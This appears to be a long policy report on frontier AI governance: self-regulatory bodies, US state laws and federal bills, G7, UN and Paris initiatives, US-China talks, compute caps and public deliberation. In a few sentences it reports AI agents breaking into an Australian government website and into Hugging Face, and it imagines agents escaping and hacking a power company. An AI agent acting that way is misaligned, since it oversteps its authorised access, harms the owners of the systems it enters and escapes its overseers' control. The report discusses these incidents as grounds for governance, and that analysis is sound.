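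Much of the burden is a fixed cost. If preparing a model for review costs $10 million, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $100 million. Hassabis's exemption would spare most small developers, but not one that built a frontier model cheaply. ARI would cover only developers that train with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. This protects small companies better, but a cheap copy of a dangerous model could fall outside the rules until the regulator revised the limits.

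Hassabis wants companies to help fix critical weaknesses found after release, but developers of open models cannot repair copies people have already downloaded. Strict testing before release therefore makes more sense for open models than for others, even though their developers often have less money to pay for it. The body could reduce this unfairness by testing open models free of charge.

Industry funding can also weaken the tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and Nguyen and colleagues fear the same conflict of interest in AI. They would let developers pay for shared testing equipment but keep industry money away from the people who define "safe". In the final phase of ARI's plan, a developer would choose one approved auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another, so a lenient auditor's report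 could be compared with one from an auditor the developer had not chosen.

Self-regulation has the advantages of speed and inside knowledge, and a private body can pay high salaries. ARI accepts that the companies have the deepest expertise, but it would have the government write the standards and let the companies only advise.

Gadinis describes how accountants made a similar body more independent. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for decades it was run like a club. The SEC refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. The committee wanted that recognition, so in 2001 it became a board separate from the industry that paid for it, with full-time members who had given up their posts at firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

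Governments could bargain with the AI authority in the same way. They could accept its certificates as proof of compliance only if most of its board were independent, its auditors could examine models in internal use, and it published failures. Until it met those conditions, the authority could still be useful for agreeing on common tests and incident reports, but it would be a mistake to rely on it to make a member abandon a profitable model.

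### What state laws and federal bills add

Three states have passed laws that make some of the voluntary measures compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. A developer can change its framework if it publishes its reasons. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and cut the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

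These laws are legally binding but don't set a common standard. ARI objects that they don't guarantee an adequate framework, so a developer can comply by making modest promises and keeping them. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue for a company that makes $50 billion, far less than a month's lead over a rival could be worth. The audits in Illinois may matter more, especially if a credible industry body or a regulator writes a standard for the auditors to use.

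*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
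| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to Amodei's aviation model. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change developers' incentives, because it could make a company pay for an accident and impose a speed limit on its rivals at the same time. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further and would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development.

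None of these proposals is law, and Trump still opposes strict regulation. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers Congress's earlier AI principles obsolete and agreement on new ones hard to reach. Even a bill that passes might come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

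## Forums that bring governments and AI companies together

National AI laws apply only within a country's borders, so several governments and heads of AI companies want international rules. Governments have held summits on AI since 2023, but the texts they produced are not binding. Cold War talks on nuclear weapons also produced little for years, until a crisis and a way to detect tests made a treaty possible.

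### Altman's offer of access

On June 17, 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had lunch with the heads of AI companies in Évian, in the French Alps. Altman, the first executive to speak, called for an international forum to set standards for advanced models. According to Axios' *New global order*, he told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

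Two weeks later, Altman set out the idea in the Financial Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the United States would lead the forum, which would bring together governments, independent technical experts and others to agree on standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are. Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology. Altman also wanted the forum to restrain developers, because commercial pressure could push them into an unsafe race.

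The week before the lunch, the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), so the offer was well timed. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said afterward that participants hoped common standards would help keep access open.

Access is a strong incentive for countries that use AI but have no frontier developer. Developers such as OpenAI already have their own models, so something else would have to make them obey the forum. Access is also a weak incentive for China, because the value of access depends on how far ahead American models are, and downloadable models are probably no more than a year behind. Some users already prefer Chinese models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his company used one to fight off OpenAI's agents because it was less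 restricted than comparable American tools, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

One of Altman's models for the forum was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, while outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. Another weakness of the model is that it treats countries unequally. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept the IAEA's inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. Altman's forum could become just as unequal, with much stricter rules for the countries that want AI than for the country that makes most of it.

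### Conditions for accepting

The think tank Brookings responded to the companies' proposal in July with *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). It calls the proposal self-serving, because one set of rules worldwide is cheaper for the companies than many, but still advises the G7 to accept it, provided that civil society and governments help write the standards and someone enforces them. Brookings also wants the standards to cover how companies behave in the market, for instance whether smaller firms can get computing power and connect their products to the leading models. It fears that purely technical standards would give an "appearance of accountability" without the substance.

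Brookings cites precedents from finance. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force, which writes rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. The rules are not a treaty, but banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with a listed country. The IMF economists Kida and Paetzold estimated in 2021 that even the milder "grey list" cut the flow of capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Brookings also cites the Basel Committee, whose rules on banks' capital are enforced by national regulators. Central banks founded the committee in 1974, and its rules became stricter after the 2008 crisis. Brookings mistakenly says the G7 created it after that crisis.

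A blacklist works when the listed party needs those enforcing it more than they need the listed party. A small country whose banks deal in dollars is in that position. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, is in a much stronger one, so an AI blacklist would probably need American support to affect those developers.

### Shared ownership or a UN agency

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further than a forum, proposing that a group of mostly democratic countries build AGI together and ban all other frontier training on their territory. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to own communications satellites jointly.

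"Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea). The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning they had agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Investors could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

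Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give an AI or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If countries held all the shares, the nine founders would have 67% of the votes, barely enough. The United States would then need the votes of every other founder or some votes from outside the group, and any four founders could block a major decision. To stop the United States from seizing the AI, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model and have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

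Forethought does not list the pace of training among its examples of major decisions, so the United States might be able to set it alone. This matters because the project would start by accelerating, funding training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to gain a lead that it could later use to slow down. Forethought accepts that AGI might arrive sooner as a result. It describes the plan as a work in progress and worries that the project could become bureaucratic or concentrate too much power.

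The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, asked people in 65 countries about other models in late 2023. According to The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people signed in to the survey and 229 answered at least one question. They could read one another's comments and revise their answers until the deadline. These shares rated each model's effectiveness as high or very high:

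| Model | Share |
|---|---|
| A multi-stakeholder body, assisted by specialised AI systems that check compliance | 51% |
| A UN agency for AGI, with existing international organisations handling some tasks | 47% |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few centres under international supervision | 42% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and other AI | 41% |

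No model got much more than half, and the gaps between neighbouring ones could be due to chance. The network's own branches recruited many of the respondents, so they were not a random sample. Respondents were surer about some of the details. When asked what a UN agency's rules should include, 70% gave nine or ten out of ten to a way of switching off an AGI that breaks the rules.

Under the UN model, national authorities would license AGI systems and the agency would certify their procedures. A developer would have to prove that its system was safe before getting a licence, and inspectors could arrive unannounced. Some respondents doubted that this would work, because the UN had not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons.

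| Design | Who decides | What is binding | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | Governments, experts and others, led by the United States | Undecided | Participants that follow the rules |
| Brookings' version | The same, with civil society and under government oversight | Standards for safety and market conduct | Smaller firms and users as well |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States on most questions, two-thirds on major ones | A ban on frontier training outside the project | Investors, and countries in good standing |
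| UN agency for AGI | UN member states, with public and private experts in management | National licences that the agency certifies | Not specified |

The Intelsat plan is the most precise about who would gain. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the AI. They would also split their 10% of the project, half of it equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with about 18% of the world's people, would own a little over 0.9% of the project, which could be worth a great deal of money but would bring very little influence.

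### From Bletchley to Geneva

No government has adopted any of these designs, but a series of summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The first summit and the second, in Seoul, led to AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, the *International AI Safety Report* and developers' promises to publish safety frameworks. Later summits focused more on investment and development. In New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding statement in favour of trustworthy AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

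The G7 summit in Évian did not produce Altman's forum either. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's own scheme under which AI companies report on their safety practices.

Three weeks later, all 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. The organisers had consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations (2026). Tanner and colleagues found that governments ranked building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is an obstacle to a safety agreement, because a government with no frontier developer and few chips may see little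 reason to use its influence to restrain models built elsewhere.

Brookings later brought together specialists to discuss the summer's meetings. Several saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### The September call and the Security Council

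On September 21 Finland's president published a much more demanding text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory tests before release and to give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". By the next day the leaders or ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed it.

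The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories could still have some leverage, because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought suggests that countries in the supply chain could threaten to withhold such equipment to win a say over American AI, but the September text contains no such threat.

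On September 23 France brought the subject to the UN Security Council. The Council had held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), but this meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue all spoke and asked for better reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Delangue made the most specific request, suggesting that companies be made to share the full record of what an agent did.

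That day's news supported them. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. A shared reporting system with a deadline might have let other governments check their own sites within days.

The speakers disagreed more about the race. Bengio said it was "not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' own choices (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Bengio is right that no law forces any of them to train a larger model, but if the companies are in an assurance game, one company slowing down may achieve little unless the others follow.

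The American delegation rejected international controls, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Either country can veto any binding measure the Security Council tries to adopt.

In November nine governments and nine companies signed a joint declaration in Paris. It is the closest anyone has come to Altman's idea of governments and developers agreeing on standards together. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Britain and Japan among the governments, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the companies. Google, Meta and Musk's company did not sign.

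The developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which would cover the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format. Much of the rest is hedged. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep the promise without changing anything. The text has no deadlines and no provision for anyone to check compliance.

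| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Main request or promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Work together to understand the risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | Open, inclusive and ethical AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries | Yes | Yes | Voluntary cooperation |
| September 2026 call | 21 countries and the European Commission | No | No | Mandatory tests, perhaps a new institution |
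| Paris, November 2026 | Nine countries, nine companies | No | No | Common evaluations, the ability to shut models down |

The only texts that both the United States and China have signed require very little of them. Forums with demanding rules have so far lacked at least one of these two countries, which matter most.

### China's organisation and the talks with Washington

China is building its own forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. President Xi Jinping gave the opening speech, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). China presents the organisation as open to all and as a way to help poorer countries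 develop their own AI. But participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and they saw more show than commitments.

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that wants to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The participants had so far seen little in it beyond that, and said many members mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Some countries are taking part in several of these efforts. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and its president went to Shanghai in July and signed the call for control of frontier models in September.

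Chinese and Western specialists discuss the same dangers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by two Chinese specialists and one from Cambridge, proposes coordinated safety evaluations, checks on whether developers keep their commitments, and joint responses to incidents. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Employees of Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu contributed, but the report does not represent the Chinese government's position and leaves out military AI.

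Direct talks between the US and Chinese governments, which Trump and Xi agreed to in Beijing in May 2026, have moved faster than the larger forums. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think such talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. That also gives Beijing a good reason to say little. After a round in September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

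During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

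Such a channel can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A prompt call from Washington could correct that impression if they believed it. But the channel does not limit what either country builds. In October, officials were discussing whether the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen could lead to AI cooperation, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

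### How talks led to the 1963 test ban

Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. They spoke for themselves, not for their governments. Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat three years earlier, and people around the world wanted the tests to stop.

Governments soon began their own talks. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed on a network of monitoring stations that could detect most nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

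The hardest problem was underground tests, because instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites, which the Soviets regarded as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", that would reduce the need for inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December and offered two or three inspections a year. He believed an American negotiator had said that a few would be enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had spoken of eight to ten.

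The two sides never agreed on the number of inspections, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to finish a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It required no inspectors because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. American aircraft, for example, had found radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb in 1949.

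Historians disagree about how much the scientists contributed. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that Pugwash and similar contacts influenced Soviet policy, especially when scientists could reach the top leaders. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), emphasises the protest movement, which made testing politically damaging. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), links the treaty to a wider settlement in Europe that kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons.

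The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which came between the moratorium's collapse and the treaty, also gave both leaders a strong personal reason to reduce the danger. The treaty did not include the scientists' best-known proposal, the black boxes. Their larger contribution probably came earlier, when they showed that fallout was harmful and tests were detectable. Officials on both sides already understood the technical options when their leaders became willing to sign.

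The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did not stop the arms race. France and China refused to sign, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. An AI agreement that limited only what outsiders can easily see might likewise push developers toward less visible methods.

### Limits, checks and a way out

AI may have had a mild version of the Cuban missile crisis in the summer of 2026, but it has no clear-cut event like an atmospheric nuclear test on which to base a limit. AI becomes more capable by degrees, and nobody has agreed on where to stop. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on "red lines" by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The September 2026 call referred to capability thresholds but did not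 name one.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed the simplest kind of limit, a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Finke concedes that such a cap would not halt progress, because data and methods would keep improving. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that, in the decade to 2023, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by roughly two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could stay under the cap and still train a model that would have needed about 240 times as much computing power at the start. Research might slow without large experiments, but negotiators would probably have to lower the cap over time to hold capabilities steady.

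Computing power depends on physical equipment, so it can be partly monitored. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and satellites can detect large data centres and their power lines. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban had a similar problem, because they could detect tremors but could not always tell whether an explosion or an earthquake had caused them.

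In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check how AI models are trained. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could pick chips at random, compare their snapshots with the record and repeat a short stretch of the training to check that the record was genuine. Governments would also need to know where all the important chips were. Nobody has yet run such a system between rival states, and each state would fear that the inspectors might steal its models.

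Any limit also needs terms for ending it, which Finke thinks have received too little attention. A country will hesitate to give up the benefits of AI if it cannot tell when the restriction will end. He examined eight cases, including agreements on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons and the climate. None specified conditions under which the treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early, and several did. Japan left the naval treaty of 1922, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States left a missile defence treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate.

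Finke compares several ways to decide when an AI limit should be relaxed. A fixed date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Proof that safety research has succeeded would be much more relevant, but experts do not agree on what would count as proof. A period without accidents might mean only that the limit was working, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.

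He therefore recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This gives everyone time to learn, but a government that wants to resume racing could simply reject every condition and then refuse the extension.

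A country could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, if something extraordinary happened. Finke bases that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, the members would have time to respond. The notice would give members less protection against one another, because the cap applies only to training. A member would already have large data centres for running its existing models, and it could start training a bigger model on the day its notice expired.

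## How the public and excluded countries get a say in what counts as benefit

Any limit on AI depends on a judgement about how much risk its benefits are worth. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a virus, though they disagree widely about the larger dangers. They have no special authority on how much of that risk people should accept for faster medical research, or on whether cheaper services matter more than secure jobs. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom, which is a judgement of this kind. He may be right, but running an AI company doesn't make him a better judge of that than a nurse or a farmer.

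In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore points out that their statement treats society as a beneficiary but gives it no say in the decisions.

### Whether elected governments are enough

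Democracies can already settle such questions through elected legislatures, which can hear experts, weigh AI against other priorities and raise taxes to share the gains. Voters can replace a legislature if they dislike the result, but they don't elect the few hundred people in a public consultation and can't vote them out.

Austin thinks the American government is failing to give the public a say. In polls that Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, 63% favoured a pause while safeguards are set up, and 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Yet Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against developers that slowed down, then settled the White House accord with their leaders without a public vote. The polls are not a clear mandate, though, because many respondents have probably never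 considered the downsides of a pause. A government can also defy a majority on one issue and still represent voters who chose it for its positions on many issues.

The case for letting elected governments decide what counts as benefit is weaker across borders. A Kenyan cannot vote in American elections, but a decision in Washington can cut off Kenyans' access to a model, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June. Kenya's government can object at the UN, but that gives it little power over an American company.

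### How deliberative polling works

An ordinary poll records what people think before they have considered a subject closely. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what they would think with more time and information. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes how Stanford runs these polls online. The usual procedure is:

1. A polling firm recruits a representative sample of the public and pays the participants. The organisers randomly assign some people to a control group, which does not join the discussions.
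2. Everyone answers a questionnaire.
3. Participants read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Outside specialists check it for balance.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in random groups of about ten, with software moderating.
5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. Group discussions and panels usually alternate.
6. Everyone answers the questionnaire again.

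Suppose support for a rule rises from 40% to 55% among participants, and from 40% to 43% in the control group because of something in the news. Deliberation then accounts for about 12 points of the participants' 15-point rise.

Changes can be much larger. At a weekend event for more than 500 American voters in 2019, the share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), participants also learn facts, and opposing camps can move closer together on complex policies rather than symbolic questions of identity. The AI specialists and superforecasters who argued for months hardly changed their views, but they had thought about the subject for longer than most members of a random sample.

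Whoever writes the briefing and chooses the panel can influence the result. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page describes a poll on using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive of AI as they learned more. Views of AI also improved at a forum on chatbots that Meta ran with Stanford for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants may have started with exaggerated fears, or the briefings may have explained AI's uses better than its dangers. Comparison with a control group cannot show which explanation is right, because the control group sees no briefing.

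### Stanford's forum on AI agents

In November 2025 Stanford ran a deliberative poll on AI agents for several companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. If about half came from each country, the margin of error for either was about six percentage points, small enough to identify a clear majority but not a narrow one.

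Participants favoured agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these riskier uses if the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred an agent that asks about their cultural norms to one that guesses them from their location or language.

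Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary says how far opinions shifted or names a product that any company changed. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of privacy, security and safeguards, which the company was already working on. The forum may have strengthened the case for such features inside the companies, but results that support existing plans are weak evidence that companies would follow public opinion against their own interests.

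The companies had a commercial reason to take part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promised them "foresight into what users want". The two guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question covered whether companies should build more capable agents or who should get the profits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are planning the industry's standards authority, were not among the six partners.

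A deliberative poll can also gather opinions on a specific law. In October 2025, Stanford asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about proposals in Colorado's AI act, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Legislators could act on the answers without a company's agreement, although the Colorado sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 points.

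### Public principles for AI models

Developers have also tried to put the public's views into the models. Anthropic trains Claude with a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to criticise and correct its answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. The participants made 1,127 proposals and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers grouped the popular proposals, rewrote them as a constitution and trained a model on it.

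About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) found that the model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well on mathematics and language tests. But *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows individual principles.

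*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the results but warns that the process is a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by favouring proposals that both main groups of voters supported. That left out questions that divided the two groups, such as whether AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first. The 90% rule at Asilomar in 2017 had a similar effect.

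The experiment changed a product. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added one of the public's principles, on being considerate to people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution of January 2026, with advice from outside experts and Claude. Landemore complains that the public had no part in it. The year before, Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, so it could have asked for their views on the constitution.

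OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 chatbot requests. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the larger disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

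The 80% may overstate the public's agreement with the Spec, because the model that applied the Spec had been trained on human preference data. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its reviewers considered dangers such as mass political manipulation, which participants could hardly see while judging one answer at a time. That was a good reason not to adopt participants' preferences automatically, but OpenAI did not ask them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. It has since said it is investing in collective alignment.

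All participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. A random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would include about 42 Americans, 180 Indians and 170 Chinese.

### Who is missing

About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, so online consultations cannot include them directly. Surveys of a chatbot's users also miss people who avoid AI or have lost work because of it. Governments speak for poorer countries at international forums, but a minister who wants data centres may not represent villagers whose water the centres would use.

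Workers are often left out too. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyans who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to make ChatGPT safer had earned less than $2 an hour. They knew firsthand how AI companies treat people, but only company representatives signed the White House accord with Trump, and only governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. A freelance translator whose clients switch to AI may have no union or charity to represent them. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) also found few public voices at the 2025 Paris summit.

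Other industries have tried to include outsiders through multi-stakeholder bodies that set standards for goods such as coffee, timber and clothing. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 of them after a decade of research. Nearly all had both companies and civil society on their main decision-making body. Among those that published who sat on it, only 13% included the people the standards were meant to protect, such as farm workers or villagers near a mine, and none gave them a majority.

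Charities were poor substitutes because many had far less money than the companies and needed the companies' support to pass a reform, while members that opposed change could drag out the process. Most of the bodies required no surprise inspections, and almost a third had no complaints procedure of their own. Of the 27 that had one, seven disclosed the outcomes of individual complaints. MSI Integrity also found that only one of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives it examined required a living wage by a fixed date.

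MSI Integrity concluded that multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs) had failed to protect human rights, although they were useful for learning and building trust. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic published a reply titled "Time to Bury MSIs? Not So Fast". MSI Integrity's review cannot show that giving affected people more power would have produced better results, because hardly any of the 40 initiatives it covered had tried this. But protections are likely to stay weak if only the companies can approve stronger rules.

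MSI Integrity prefers programmes that workers design and can legally enforce. One example is the Fair Food Program, which Florida tomato pickers started. Buyers such as Walmart and McDonald's sign binding agreements to stop buying from farms that the programme suspends for abuse, and workers can report problems at any hour. AI developers could sign similar contracts with the people who label their data. These contracts would protect those workers but would not give them a say in how fast AI develops.

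### A global consultation, and the case against more voices

Landemore proposes consulting the whole world in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, producing a draft within months. People from different countries would then discuss and revise the draft online. Finally, citizens' assemblies of randomly chosen people would deliberate at length in every country and send their results to a global assembly.

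Landemore concedes that the first stage would exclude many people. She also concedes that the models summarising the answers have their own slant, so she wants people to check the summaries. *The Economist* compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises the wider reliance on temporary assemblies and argues for more attention to lasting democratic publics. A union, for example, can keep pressing its demands after an assembly has disbanded.

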